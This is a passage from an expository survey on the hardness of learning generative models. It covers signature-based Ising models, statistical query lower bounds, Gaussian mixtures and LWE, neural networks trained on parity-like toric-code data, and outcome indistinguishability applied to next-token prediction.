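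The symmetric matrix J contains the couplings between pairs of spins, and the vector h pulls individual spins towards +1 or −1. If two spins have a coupling of 0.4 and no other influences, they agree with probability e^0.4/(e^0.4 + e^−0.4) ≈ 69%.

Ising models belong to a larger class called Markov random fields. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) proved that learning to sample is hard for censored Markov random fields, where the learner sees only some of the variables. Their result assumes that the learner has samples but not the parameters. According to Risteski and Vuong, they built on a technique of Bogdanov and colleagues (2008) for embedding a circuit in such a model.

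Risteski and Vuong prove hardness for ordinary Ising models, in which the learner sees every spin and also knows the parameters J and h exactly. Knowing the parameters gives the learner little extra help, because the total influence on each spin in their models is bounded, and efficient algorithms can estimate the parameters of such models from samples. A learner that estimates the parameters and then tries to sample from the resulting model fails at the sampling step. In other Ising models, Koehler and colleagues (2025) found that learning to sample is easier than learning the parameters.

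Learning to sample from an Ising model can become hard once the model's spectral width, the largest eigenvalue of J minus the smallest, exceeds 1. If every pair of the N spins has coupling β/N, the spectral width is β. The spins are only loosely correlated when β is below 1, but tend to be mostly +1 or mostly −1 when it is above 1. Earlier researchers had found efficient algorithms that learn to sample from any Ising model with spectral width below 1. Risteski and Vuong show that for every constant γ > 1, some family of models with spectral width between 1 and γ is hard.

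### Samples as signed messages

The hardness comes from digital signatures, as in the 3-CNF result of De and colleagues. Risteski and Vuong turn the circuit that checks signatures into an Ising model. Some spins encode a message, others encode a signature, and the rest encode the intermediate steps of the check. The couplings penalise errors in the check and invalid signatures, so nearly all the probability falls on strings that encode a valid signed message. The model's parameters depend only on the public key.

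Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn to sample from these models. A forger could compute J and h from the public key, ask the signer to sign some random messages, convert the signed messages into samples and run the learner on them. A typical sample from the learned program would contain a valid signature on a new message.

For this to work, the signed messages must have the same distribution as the learner's usual training data. The signature scheme must therefore give every message the same number of valid signatures, and the signer must pick among them uniformly. Waters's 2005 scheme has both properties, although Risteski and Vuong's method also works with other schemes.

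Waters' scheme is secure under the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption. The assumption applies to a group (a set of elements with a multiplication rule) in which every element is a power of a single element g. It states that no efficient algorithm can find g^(αβ) from g, g^α and g^β when the exponents α and β are random and secret. For example, if g = 2, α = 3, β = 5 and multiplication is modulo 23, the problem is to find 2¹⁵ = 16 from 2, 8 and 9. This is easy by trial and error, but a cryptographic group has far too many elements for that.

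The scheme also needs a pairing, an efficient map e that satisfies e(g^α, g^β) = e(g, g^(αβ)). With a pairing, anyone can check a proposed answer to the Diffie–Hellman problem, even though finding the answer is assumed to be hard. A large quantum computer would break this assumption, because it could recover α from g^α.

The couplings that enforce the check are strong, so the model is far above the threshold. To bring it close to the threshold of 1, Risteski and Vuong replace each spin with a large group of weakly coupled spins whose majority represents the original. The probability of each pattern of majorities in the new model is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the corresponding pattern's probability in the old one, for a constant ε.

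An error of this size would be noticeable over thousands of samples. To avoid it, the forger randomly discards some of the signed messages, with probabilities chosen to correct the difference between the two models, and then fills in the individual spins of each group.

### Repeating the data or producing impossible strings

Risteski and Vuong also show that efficient learners fail on these models in two ways. With overwhelming probability, an efficient learner's output either contains a message from the training data, which they call memorization, or belongs to a set of strings that the true model almost never produces, which they call hallucination. A memorized output doesn't have to be an exact copy of a training string, because its signature and other spins can differ.

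The probability of avoiding both failures is at most about k·ε_CDH times a polynomial in N, where k is the number of training samples and ε_CDH is the probability that an efficient algorithm solves the Diffie–Hellman problem. The theorem holds for k up to roughly the cube root of the time for which the Diffie–Hellman problem remains hard, ignoring polynomial factors in N.

Anyone with the parameters and the training data can easily detect these failures by checking whether an output has a valid signature and whether its message is new. Random noise therefore wouldn't pass as a copy of these models, although it would pass as a copy of the pseudorandom-function target.

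Even the much easier task of turning k samples into k + 1 strings that look like independent samples is impossible for an efficient program. The true model almost never repeats a message, so the k + 1 strings would have to contain k + 1 different messages with valid signatures. At least one of those messages would be new, so the program would have forged its signature. The hidden-coin learner, by contrast, could turn one stored sample into any number of fresh ones.

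The dichotomy applies to a family of models designed to contain signatures, and Risteski and Vuong don't claim that ordinary generative models must memorize or hallucinate for the same reason. Many Ising models above the threshold are easy to imitate. For example, if all the couplings are equal and h is zero, the probability of a string depends only on how many of its spins are +1, so a program can draw that number first and then arrange the spins at random.

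## What do statistical query lower bounds show?

Most of the hardness results so far assume that some problem, usually from cryptography, has no efficient algorithm. Statistical query lower bounds don't need such an assumption because they apply only to learners that use samples solely to estimate averages. Most practical learning methods work this way, and researchers have proved that no such method can efficiently learn certain classes of distributions.

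### Learning from averages

In the statistical query (SQ) model, the learner queries an oracle instead of seeing samples. It picks a function h that gives each string a number between −1 and 1, and the oracle returns the average of h over the distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. For example, to estimate how often strings contain "cat", the learner picks the function that equals 1 on strings containing "cat" and 0 on all others. If the true frequency is 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the oracle may return any number from 0.09 to 0.11.

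Kearns introduced the statistical query model to design algorithms that learn yes-or-no rules despite wrong labels. Random errors change averages predictably. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, the labels' correlation with any function of the inputs shrinks to 0.8 of its true value, so the learner can divide by 0.8 to correct it. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) extended the model to any problem about an unknown distribution, including learning the distribution.

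A learner with samples can answer a query itself by averaging h over about 1/τ² of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 106,000 samples are enough to estimate the answer to within 0.01 with 99% probability. A tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 10²⁰ samples. A useful lower bound must therefore show that the learner needs either a huge number of queries or a tolerance too fine to achieve with any realistic number of samples.

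The model limits only the information the learner receives. The learner can choose each query based on earlier answers and compute for as long as it likes between queries. Feldman and colleagues even allow functions h that would take exponential time to evaluate. Because the model doesn't limit computation, the proofs don't have to settle whether P equals NP.

### Each query rules out few parities

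Suppose each sample consists of 100 random bits followed by their parity on a secret subset S, with no noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. For each one, the function c_S equals +1 on strings whose last bit is the correct parity for S and −1 on the rest. Strings with c_S = +1 are twice as likely under this distribution as under 101 fair coin flips, and the others never occur. The average of a query function h under this distribution is therefore its coin-flip average plus a_S, where a_S is the coin-flip average of h × c_S.

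For two different subsets S and T, the functions c_S and c_T agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. We can think of them as perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the space of all functions on strings. Since h never exceeds 1 in size, it is a vector of length at most 1, and a_S is its component in the direction of c_S. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\sum_S a_S^2 \le 1.$$

The squares of the a_S add up to at most 1, which limits what any query can do. If h is c_S itself, then a_S = 1 and the answer shows whether S is the secret subset, but it reveals nothing about the other subsets. If h instead correlates slightly with many subsets, at most 10,000 of them can have |a_S| above 0.01.

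Suppose the oracle answers every query with the coin-flip average. At tolerance 0.01, each such answer is valid for all but at most 10,000 subsets, so after q queries at least 2¹⁰⁰ − 10,000q subsets are still consistent with the answers. The learner therefore needs about 10²⁶ queries to be sure of finding S, which would take four billion years at a billion queries per second. With 10% noise, the differences from the coin-flip average shrink to 0.8 × a_S, and each query rules out at most 6,400 subsets.

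The bound covers generators as well as evaluators because, as Nietner points out, the form of the hypothesis doesn't matter. The distributions for two different subsets are at total variation distance 1/2, so a learner with unlimited time can work out the subset S from any hypothesis within less than 1/4 of the target. The bound rules out any learner that uses only a feasible number of averages, but it is still open whether an efficient learner could find a generator for noisy parities from samples.

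In general, a learner with tolerance τ needs about 2ⁿτ² queries, so a finer tolerance helps only gradually. Nietner's version of the bound still requires on the order of 2^(n/3) queries at a tolerance of about 2^(−n/3). For n = 100, that is around ten billion queries, each of which would take about 10²⁰ samples to simulate.

Feldman and colleagues generalize the argument to other distributions by measuring the correlation between D₁ and D₂ relative to a reference distribution D:

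$$\chi_D(D_1,D_2)=\sum_x \frac{D_1(x)\,D_2(x)}{D(x)}-1.$$

Suppose there are s candidates, the correlation between any two is at most γ in absolute value, and each candidate's correlation with itself is at most β. Then for any γ′ > 0, a learner needs at least sγ′/(β − γ) queries of tolerance √(γ + γ′). For the parities, s = 2¹⁰⁰, γ = 0 and β = 1, so γ′ = 0.0001 again gives a lower bound of about 10²⁶ queries.

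### Which algorithms the bounds cover

Feldman and colleagues list many methods that a learner can carry out with statistical queries, including principal component analysis, k-means clustering, expectation maximization and Markov chain Monte Carlo. Gradient descent also qualifies because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients on single samples, so each coordinate takes one query after the learner scales it to lie between −1 and 1. The bounds also extend to algorithms that see only one bit computed from each fresh sample.

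Asking about several examples at once doesn't help much. Blum and colleagues consider queries about groups of t examples, such as "how often do two random examples have the same label?". They show that if a class of functions can be learned with such queries, for t up to order log n, then queries about single examples are enough to predict its labels at least slightly better than guessing.

Gaussian elimination on noiseless parities escapes the bounds because it adds individual samples together, and averages lose the information this requires. At the time of their paper, Feldman and colleagues knew of no other algorithm that provably had no statistical query version.

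A related method, Blum and colleagues' block-by-block elimination, works even with noise if the parity depends only on the first log₂ n × log₂ log₂ n of n bits. For n = 65,536 that is 64 bits. An SQ learner then faces 2⁶⁴ candidates and needs more than 10¹¹ queries, even at tolerance 0.0001. With 10% noise, the elimination algorithm can split the 64 bits into three blocks and use about eight million examples per run. Each run adds examples four at a time and gets one bit of the secret right about 70% of the time, so a majority vote over a hundred or so runs settles that bit. As n grows, the algorithm's running time stays polynomial, but the number of queries an SQ learner needs grows faster than any polynomial.

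An SQ lower bound is a theorem about a large family of methods, so a problem that is hard for all of them may still be easy for another algorithm. A problem can also be computationally hard but take few statistical queries. Suppose each sample is a random input to a pseudorandom function together with the function's value, which is twice as long as the key. One sample typically fits only one key, so an SQ learner could recover the first bit of the key by asking for the average of "the first bit of the key that fits this sample", and the other bits in the same way. A 128-bit key would take 128 queries at a coarse tolerance, although no efficient program could evaluate the query functions. *Continuous LWE* (2020) notes more generally that computational hardness doesn't imply SQ hardness, because the queries need not be efficient to compute.

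### Hiding a direction in Gaussian data

Parities have a brittle structure that could seem artificial. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) proved similar bounds for more natural data, points with n real coordinates, in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*. Their construction starts with a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and each follows the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the same in every direction. The construction then replaces the bell curve along a secret direction v with another distribution A, and keeps the data Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to v.

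We choose an A that resembles the bell curve in its moments, the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. For example, A could be 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its variance is 1, its fourth moment is 3 and its odd moments are all 0, as for the bell curve. The two distributions first differ in the sixth moment, which is 9 for A and 15 for the bell curve. To get a smooth distribution, we can pull the three points slightly inwards and blur each into a narrow Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The first five moments still match, and the sixth is now about 9.2.

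The data then lie in three thin parallel slabs, which researchers call pancakes. Anyone who knows v can project the points onto it and see three separate clusters after a few dozen samples. In other directions the clusters overlap, because projecting onto a direction at angle θ to v scales A by cos θ and adds independent Gaussian noise. The proof expands A as the bell curve plus a series of corrections, one for each degree, built from the Hermite polynomials. Projecting at angle θ multiplies the degree-i correction by cosⁱθ. If the first m moments of A match those of the bell curve, the corrections of degree 1 to m are zero, so the remaining signal shrinks at least as fast as cos^(m+1) θ. In 1,000 dimensions a random direction typically has cos θ ≈ 0.03, so with m = 5 the signal shrinks by a factor of about a billion.

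The same calculation bounds the correlation between the distributions for two directions v and v′, relative to the standard Gaussian N:

$$|\chi_N(P_v,P_{v'})|\;\le\;|v\cdot v'|^{\,m+1}\,\chi^2(A).$$

Here v·v′ is the cosine of the angle between v and v′, and χ²(A) measures how far A is from the bell curve (about 3.9 in the example). High-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The distributions for these directions are almost uncorrelated, so the argument for parities applies again. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, when n is large enough compared with m, the learner needs at least n^(m+1) queries unless its tolerance is smaller than about n^(−(m+1)(1/4−c/2)) times √χ²(A), where c is any constant between 0 and 1/2.

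A learner can always look for v in the lowest-order moments that differ from the Gaussian's, but there are too many of them. In the example, these moments are averages of products of six coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates there are more than 10¹⁵ such products, and the average of a typical one differs from its Gaussian value by about six billionths.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

Each pancake is a Gaussian flattened in one direction, so the example is a mixture of three Gaussians. More generally, a mixture of k Gaussians can match the first 2k − 1 moments of the bell curve. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that an SQ learner needs at least n^(2k) queries to learn a mixture of k Gaussians, even to within total variation distance 1/2, unless its tolerance is finer than about n^(−k/6). The theorem requires n to be at least of order k⁸, and it holds even when the components barely overlap.

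Ignoring constants, a statistical query algorithm for learning a mixture of k = 6 Gaussians in n = 10⁷ dimensions needs 10⁸⁴ queries unless its tolerance is finer than 10⁻⁷, which would take about 10¹⁴ samples per query. Far fewer samples contain enough information to learn the mixture. Diakonikolas and colleagues put the number at order k log n for their hard family, or around a hundred here. Polynomially many samples are enough for any mixture of k Gaussians, but known algorithms for the general case take time that grows as n to a power of at least k.

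If the number of Gaussians, k, is fixed, n^(2k) is a polynomial in n, so the problem is formally hard only if k grows. The proof also depends on the components being flattened, so it doesn't apply to mixtures of round Gaussians, for which faster algorithms exist.

The construction also gives a lower bound for estimating the mean of a single Gaussian from slightly corrupted data. Suppose an adversary can alter a fraction ε of the distribution, both removing probability and adding it elsewhere. With order n/ε² samples and unlimited time, a learner can get within order ε of the original Gaussian in total variation distance. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an SQ learner needs more than polynomially many queries to reach that error. An efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee only error of order ε√(log(1/ε)), which is about twice as large at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. If the adversary can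 only add points, an efficient algorithm reaches order ε.

### Lattice algorithms and learning with errors

If the pancakes have no thickness, the hidden direction v can be easy to find. Suppose the points lie exactly at whole-number positions along v, up to a known scale. Any n + 1 points in n dimensions have a weighted sum equal to zero, with weights the learner can compute. The same weighted sum of their positions along v must also be zero. The learner knows the weights and has to find the positions, which are small whole numbers.

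If the coefficients were 0.3172, 0.5461 and 0.8633 and each position were 1 or −1, the only solutions would be 0.3172 + 0.5461 − 0.8633 = 0 and the same equation with every sign reversed. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm can find such combinations efficiently when the learner knows the coefficients to enough digits. It searches for unusually short vectors in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors.

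*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) uses LLL to solve an exact, evenly spaced version of the hidden-direction problem in polynomial time from only n + 1 samples. This beats every method based on low-degree polynomials of the data, another broad class researchers use to gauge hardness. The result is consistent with the SQ bounds, whose hard examples have pancakes of non-negligible thickness. That thickness adds errors to the digits LLL relies on, much as label noise defeats Gaussian elimination on long parities.

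There is also cryptographic evidence that thick pancakes are hard to learn. Learning with errors (LWE) is a relative of LPN in which the arithmetic is modulo a larger number and every equation is off by a small amount. *Continuous LWE*, by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, defines a version with real numbers. Each sample consists of a Gaussian point and the fractional part of its position along a hidden direction, with a small error added. Points whose fractional part is near zero lie in evenly spaced pancakes, so one could use a learner for mixtures of Gaussians to find the direction.

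Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for learning mixtures of order √n Gaussians in n dimensions would yield efficient quantum algorithms for lattice problems that experts believe are hard even for quantum computers. Their result holds even if the learner only has to estimate the density. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) extends the hardness to n^ε Gaussians for any constant ε > 0, assuming that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm. In a million dimensions, √n is 1,000 components and n^0.1 is about four.

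The SQ bound is unconditional, but it doesn't rule out methods that use individual samples, as LLL does. The cryptographic result covers every efficient algorithm, but it would fail if LWE turned out to be easy. An efficient algorithm for thick pancakes would have to use individual samples and also break LWE, so the case for hardness is stronger there than for noiseless parities, where only the SQ bound exists.

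### Neural networks trained on parity-like data

The SQ model only approximates gradient training, so real networks may not fail where the bounds suggest. Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlearnable phases of matter* on networks that, like language models, produce a string one symbol at a time.

The main data come from the toric code, a scheme that protects quantum information by spreading it over a grid. Each grid point has a check bit, and an error on the link between two neighbouring points flips the check bits at both ends. The simulation starts with a 7 × 7 grid of zeros with opposite edges joined, and puts an error on each link with probability p. Each error flips two bits, so the number of 1s is always even.

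When p is small, the check bits that equal 1 come in nearby pairs, and a network can learn the pattern from small neighbourhoods. Above p of about 0.109, the pairs overlap so much that small groups of bits no longer reveal that the total is even. Kumar and colleagues call two distributions locally indistinguishable if they are far apart as a whole but every function of a few bits has almost the same average under both. Above the threshold, the distribution of the check bits is locally indistinguishable from a corresponding one in which the total is always odd.

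For each value of p, the experiments used up to 30 copies of a convolutional network, trained from different random starting points with 100,000 training strings, batches of 128 and 400,000 steps. Below the threshold, deeper networks came closer to the true distribution. Above it, the KL divergence never fell below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (one bit), and the networks generated odd and even strings equally often. We would expect both results from a network that had learned everything except the parity. Recurrent networks and transformers gave similar results.

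A loss of one bit over a 49-bit string averages only 0.02 bits per symbol. Gaussian elimination on about sixty of the same strings would easily reveal the missing rule, that the total is always even, because the data contain no violations of it. The failure comes from the training method, as the SQ bounds suggest.

A one-parameter model shows what happens to the gradient. Suppose the target is the uniform distribution over strings with an even number of 1s. The model draws such a string and then flips each of its n bits with probability r, so it matches the target perfectly at r = 0. Kumar and colleagues calculate that the slope of the KL divergence with respect to r is

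$$\frac{2n(1-2r)^{n-1}}{1+(1-2r)^n}.$$

For n = 49 and r = 0.25, the slope is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so gradient descent barely moves. At r = 0.01, the slope is 27. The starting point therefore matters a lot, and in the experiments a network initialized at the parity distribution learned the target without difficulty.

Their proof of hardness applies to queries that each depend on only a few bits. They consider gradient descent with a little random noise of size σ added at every step. If no query's average differs by more than δ between two distributions, then after T steps of size g, the total variation distance between the two networks' parameters is at most

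$$\frac{g\,\delta\,\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma}.$$

When two distributions are locally indistinguishable, δ is exponentially small, so training on either one leads to nearly the same network. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that training amounts to making statistical queries about a few bits at a time. Kumar and colleagues support this assumption by observing that networks tend to learn simple local patterns first, and they derive it for recurrent networks whose memory fades quickly.

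Without this restriction, a single known distribution can't be hard in the SQ model, since a learner could output it without making any queries. Kumar and colleagues therefore hide the n-bit parity among 2n bits in one of 2ⁿ ways and prove that detecting it takes exponentially many queries of any kind. To extend the result to the original distribution, they assume that all 2ⁿ arrangements are equally hard for a randomly initialized network to learn. This assumption is plausible for network training, but it doesn't prove that the original distribution is hard for every SQ learner.

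Gradient descent with small batches falls outside the SQ model. A gradient computed from a few samples can carry information about those particular samples, so in principle training can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. This requires a specially designed setup, and the networks in the experiments, trained with batches of 128, showed no sign of it.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that some distributions are easy to learn from local queries. Suppose a stretch B of a string separates A on its left from C on its right. If A gives almost no information about C once B is known, a learner can estimate the distribution of short overlapping stretches and join them together. The Markov length ξ is the distance over which the remaining information fades as B gets longer. The number of queries is polynomial in the string length n for any fixed ξ, but the bound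 is greater than n^(4ξ+1). With ξ = 3 and n = 100, it exceeds 10²⁶, as does the bound for finding a parity on 100 bits at tolerance 0.01.

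## Is a copy good enough if no efficient test can tell it apart?

Each string from the pseudorandom-function target is a random x followed by f_k(x), where k is a secret key. Uniformly random bits are almost the worst possible copy of this target. With 128-bit halves, the target is uniform over 2¹²⁸ strings and the random bits are uniform over 2²⁵⁶, so their total variation distance is 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, where the maximum is 1. Yet nobody without the key can efficiently tell the two apart, because a program that could would also tell the outputs of f_k from random values.

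Total variation distance and KL divergence count every difference between two distributions, even those nobody can detect. A weaker standard counts only the differences that some efficient test can find. The hidden coin is also trivial to copy under this standard, if we make the quadratic residue assumption. A program that stores only N and prints squares of random numbers modulo N passes every efficient test that isn't given the factors of N, even if only 70% of the target's numbers are residues.

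The signature-based Ising models are hard to learn even by the weaker standard, because a tester with the public parameters and the training data can tell any efficient learner's copy apart from the original. Risteski and Vuong note that this is relevant to generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator could detect that the generator had failed, but no efficient training method could fix the generator.

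### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) formally defined the weaker standard in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. They consider programs, called predictors, that give each individual i a probability p̃ᵢ of a yes-or-no outcome, such as being alive five years after a diagnosis. Nobody can check this probability directly, because each patient's outcome is observed only once.

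They compare outcomes instead. To get a real data point, draw a patient and record what happened. To get a simulated one, draw a patient from the same population and toss a coin that lands on "survived" with probability p̃ᵢ. A distinguisher A looks at a patient and an outcome and accepts or rejects. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, with error ε, if every A in the class satisfies

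$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o_i^{\text{real}})=1]-\Pr[A(i,o_i^{\text{simulated}})=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient program can tell from the records which are which. A predictor that gives every patient a 0.5 chance of survival then passes every efficient test, although it is off by 0.5 for each of them.

The definition becomes stricter as the class of tests grows. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that if the class contains every possible test, the largest gap equals the predictor's average absolute error. This is also the total variation distance between the real and simulated data. In the example, the test that accepts a survivor from the doomed half would tell the simulated data from the real data, but no efficient program can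 run it.

### Four levels of access

A tester may also get to examine the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate the options with a medical board that audits a survival predictor.

- With no access, the board sees only patients and outcomes, real or simulated.
- With sample access, it also sees the prediction for each of these patients.
- With oracle access, it can ask for the prediction for any patient, including ones it makes up.
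- With code access, it can read the program.

A board with sample access sees each patient's prediction, so it can catch errors that a board without access misses. Suppose every patient has a true survival probability of 0.5, but the predictor assigns 0.7 to half of them and 0.3 to the other half, based on an arbitrary scrambling of their records. The predictions average 0.5 in any simple group of patients, so a board without access can't detect the error. A board with access can count the patients who were assigned 0.7 and survived. These patients make up 25% of the real data but 35% of the data simulated from the predictor.

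Oracle access helps only if the board can choose its queries after seeing the patient. If the board makes all its queries beforehand and keeps a short summary of the answers, it gains nothing over sample access, because a class of circuits can contain a separate test for each possible summary.

### Tests as groups of patients

These standards are closely related to ideas from research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor is multi-accurate for a collection of groups if its average prediction within each group is close to the fraction of that group with a positive outcome. It is multicalibrated if this also holds among the members of each group who received the same prediction. For example, about 20% of the smokers given a 20% chance of survival should survive.

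Dwork and colleagues show that multi-accuracy corresponds to tests with no access to the predictor, and multicalibration to tests with sample access. A group can be turned into a test that accepts if the patient belongs to the group and survived. A test gives two groups, the patients for whom it would accept "survived" and those for whom it would accept "died". The gap between the test's acceptance rates on real and predicted outcomes is at most the sum of the predictor's errors on the two groups.

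The conversion loses accuracy when groups are small. To guarantee calibration within 0.1 for groups that contain at least 5% of the population, with predictions rounded to ten values, the theorem requires a gap of at most 0.00005 on the corresponding tests.

### Building a predictor by repeated correction

A learner can build an outcome-indistinguishable predictor by starting with a prediction of 0.5 for everyone and correcting it whenever a test accepts real and simulated data at different rates. Suppose the learner is predicting survival, 30% of patients smoke, and 20% of smokers survive. The test "smoker and survived" accepts 6% of the real data and 15% of the simulated data, a gap of −0.09. The learner adds half the gap to the prediction for every smoker, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.455. It repeats this until no test has a gap larger than ε in absolute value.

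If a test has a gap larger than ε, correcting the predictor reduces the mean squared difference between its predictions and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. This difference starts at no more than 1/4, so the learner makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 when ε = 0.1. The learner doesn't need the true probabilities, because it can estimate the gaps from outcomes.

The finished predictor is a sum of tests, so its size depends on the size of the tests, not on how complicated the real process is. Oracle access makes the predictor much larger, because a test that queries it contains copies of the current version, and each correction adds such a test to the next version. With ten queries per test, the bound on the predictor's size after 33 corrections is about 10³³ times the size of a test.

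| Access | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|
| None | of order s/ε² |
| Samples | of order s/ε² |
| Queries | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Here s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries each makes, and d is the number of bits that describe an individual. The last row assumes that s may grow polynomially with d and with the length of the predictor's code.

Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some such growth is unavoidable when tests can query the predictor. In their example, individuals are networks of d points, and the outcome at level j is a bit computed from the number of groups of j points all connected to one another. Counting these groups seems to take time d^(αj) for some constant α, but a test can check the count without doing all this work by querying the predictor about smaller groups. To count groups of four, it adds up the predictor's counts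 of groups of three among each point's neighbours and divides by four. A predictor that gives correct counts for groups of three must therefore also give correct counts for groups of four to pass the test, and so on up the levels.

Each test takes only about d³ steps. But under the assumption about counting, no predictor that runs much faster than d^(αk) can pass the tests for all levels up to k with error 1/(100k). Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, for example in criminal justice, should be able to query the program, because past predictions allow only weaker tests.

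### Tests that have the key built in

Building the predictor doesn't take much data. According to Hu and colleagues, the original analysis needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ log(|D|/(εδ)) samples for a finite class D of tests and failure probability δ. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about seven million samples. They replace log |D| with the class's fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of individuals on which the tests can produce every pattern of answers. This dimension can be finite even when the class is infinite.

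The difficulty is again computational. In each round, the learner has to find a test that the current predictor fails, and the obvious way is to try every test in the class. If the class contains every circuit up to the size needed to compute f_k, one of them has the right key built in. A predictor that passes all of these tests must therefore predict the bits of f_k(x) from x. An efficient learner cannot construct such a predictor from samples, even though a small one exists.

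Noise is therefore a good copy of the pseudorandom target if it only has to pass the tests that someone could find efficiently, but not if it has to pass every small test that exists.

### From next tokens to passages

A person who judges a language model usually reads whole passages. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether a model trained only to predict the next token can also produce passages that are hard to tell from the original's. Their distinguisher sees a prefix and the k tokens after it, and accepts or rejects. Its advantage compares the copy Q with the original P after the same prefixes:

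$$a(d)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\Pr_{x\sim Q}[d_i(x)=1\mid x_{<i}=y_{<i}]-d_i(y)\Big)\right].$$

The formula cuts a real text y at position i and has the copy continue from there. It then compares how often the test accepts the copy's continuation with how often it accepts the real one, and averages over all n positions.

For example, a model that looks only at the previous two tokens writes plausible three-token sequences, but a test that reads longer passages can find grammatical errors. Suppose the test accepts any passage with such an error, and that this includes 30% of the model's passages and 10% of the real ones. Its advantage is then 0.2.

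A test like this can be used to improve the copy. Take every passage that the test accepts, multiply its probability by e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In a single block of text, the copy's error rate falls from 30% to about 26%. In a long text the k-token windows overlap, so Cao and Vempala cut the text into separate blocks of k tokens, choosing the starting point that gives the test the largest advantage. They prove that a test with advantage α always allows a correction that lowers the average next-token loss by at least

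$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}\ \text{nats per token}.$$

The corrected copy must still produce text one token at a time. To find the probability of the next token, it must add up the corrected probabilities of all the ways to complete the current block. Cao and Vempala show how to do this with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads tokens in order and carries a fixed amount of memory from one to the next. The RNN saves its memory at the start of the block and tries every completion on a separate copy of that memory. It reuses the same nodes for all the completions, so it grows only a little with each correction, but the computation takes much longer.

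The main result is that the trainer doesn't need to know the test. Consider a series of size limits, each slightly larger than the last, and the RNN with the lowest possible loss at each size. If some test of bounded size had an advantage above ε against the best RNN at one size, the correction would give a network that fits within the next size limit and has a loss lower by at least ε²/(4k). So if the best RNN at the next size doesn't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists.

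Big improvements can happen only a limited number of times, because the loss starts at no more than the logarithm of the number of tokens and cannot go below zero. With two tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2,772. Cao and Vempala choose a starting size at random from a series ten times as long as this limit, then train at that size and the next. With at least 90% probability, the improvement between the two is too small for a distinguishing test to exist.

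For a fixed alphabet, the size of the resulting network is of order k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test. The length of the document doesn't appear in the bound. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and tests of 1,000 nodes, the formula gives about a billion nodes, ignoring constants.

### What training would have to achieve

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss among all RNNs within the limits on size, memory and running time, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. It also uses the expected loss on the true distribution, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many samples a learner would need to approximate that loss.

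If the LPN assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can do this minimisation in general. A small RNN with the secret subset built in has the lowest possible loss on noisy parity strings, so a method that always found the best network would learn noisy parities. In the pseudorandom example, a test with the key can check each bit of f_k(x). When the second half of the string is noise, half of its bits are wrong on average, which gives the test an advantage of 0.25 even with k = 1. By the theorem, for ε below 0.25 and large enough ℓ, the lowest-loss network therefore predicts f_k better than noise does, but because f_k is pseudorandom, no efficient training method can find that network.

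The network may also be too slow to use. The theorem's bound on its running time grows as (k2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²). With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ if the constant in the exponent is 1.

For some texts, this slowness seems unavoidable. Cao and Vempala consider texts that give a random large number followed by its prime factors. A small test can multiply the factors and check that they are prime, but a model given only the number has to factor it to continue the text, which experts believe is infeasible. A program that writes the whole text avoids this by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, as in the earlier examples where generating was easier than predicting.

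Averaging over positions also makes some failures easy to miss. For example, the copy of the parity machine that outputs 1,000 random bits and then a fair coin flip gets the last bit wrong 40 percentage points more often than the original does. A test with k = 100 that knows the subset can detect this from only 100 of the 1,001 starting positions, so its advantage is 0.4 × 100/1001 ≈ 0.04. The copy therefore passes at ε = 0.05 without using the parity.

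### Generating text without assuming a distribution

The results so far assume that the original is a fixed distribution. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops this assumption. In each round, a learner sees some information, such as the text so far, and outputs a distribution over possible outcomes, such as the next token. It then sees the real outcome, which an adversary may have chosen. The learner succeeds if, for every test in a given class, the test's total over T rounds is about the same for the real outcomes as for outcomes drawn from the learner's distributions.

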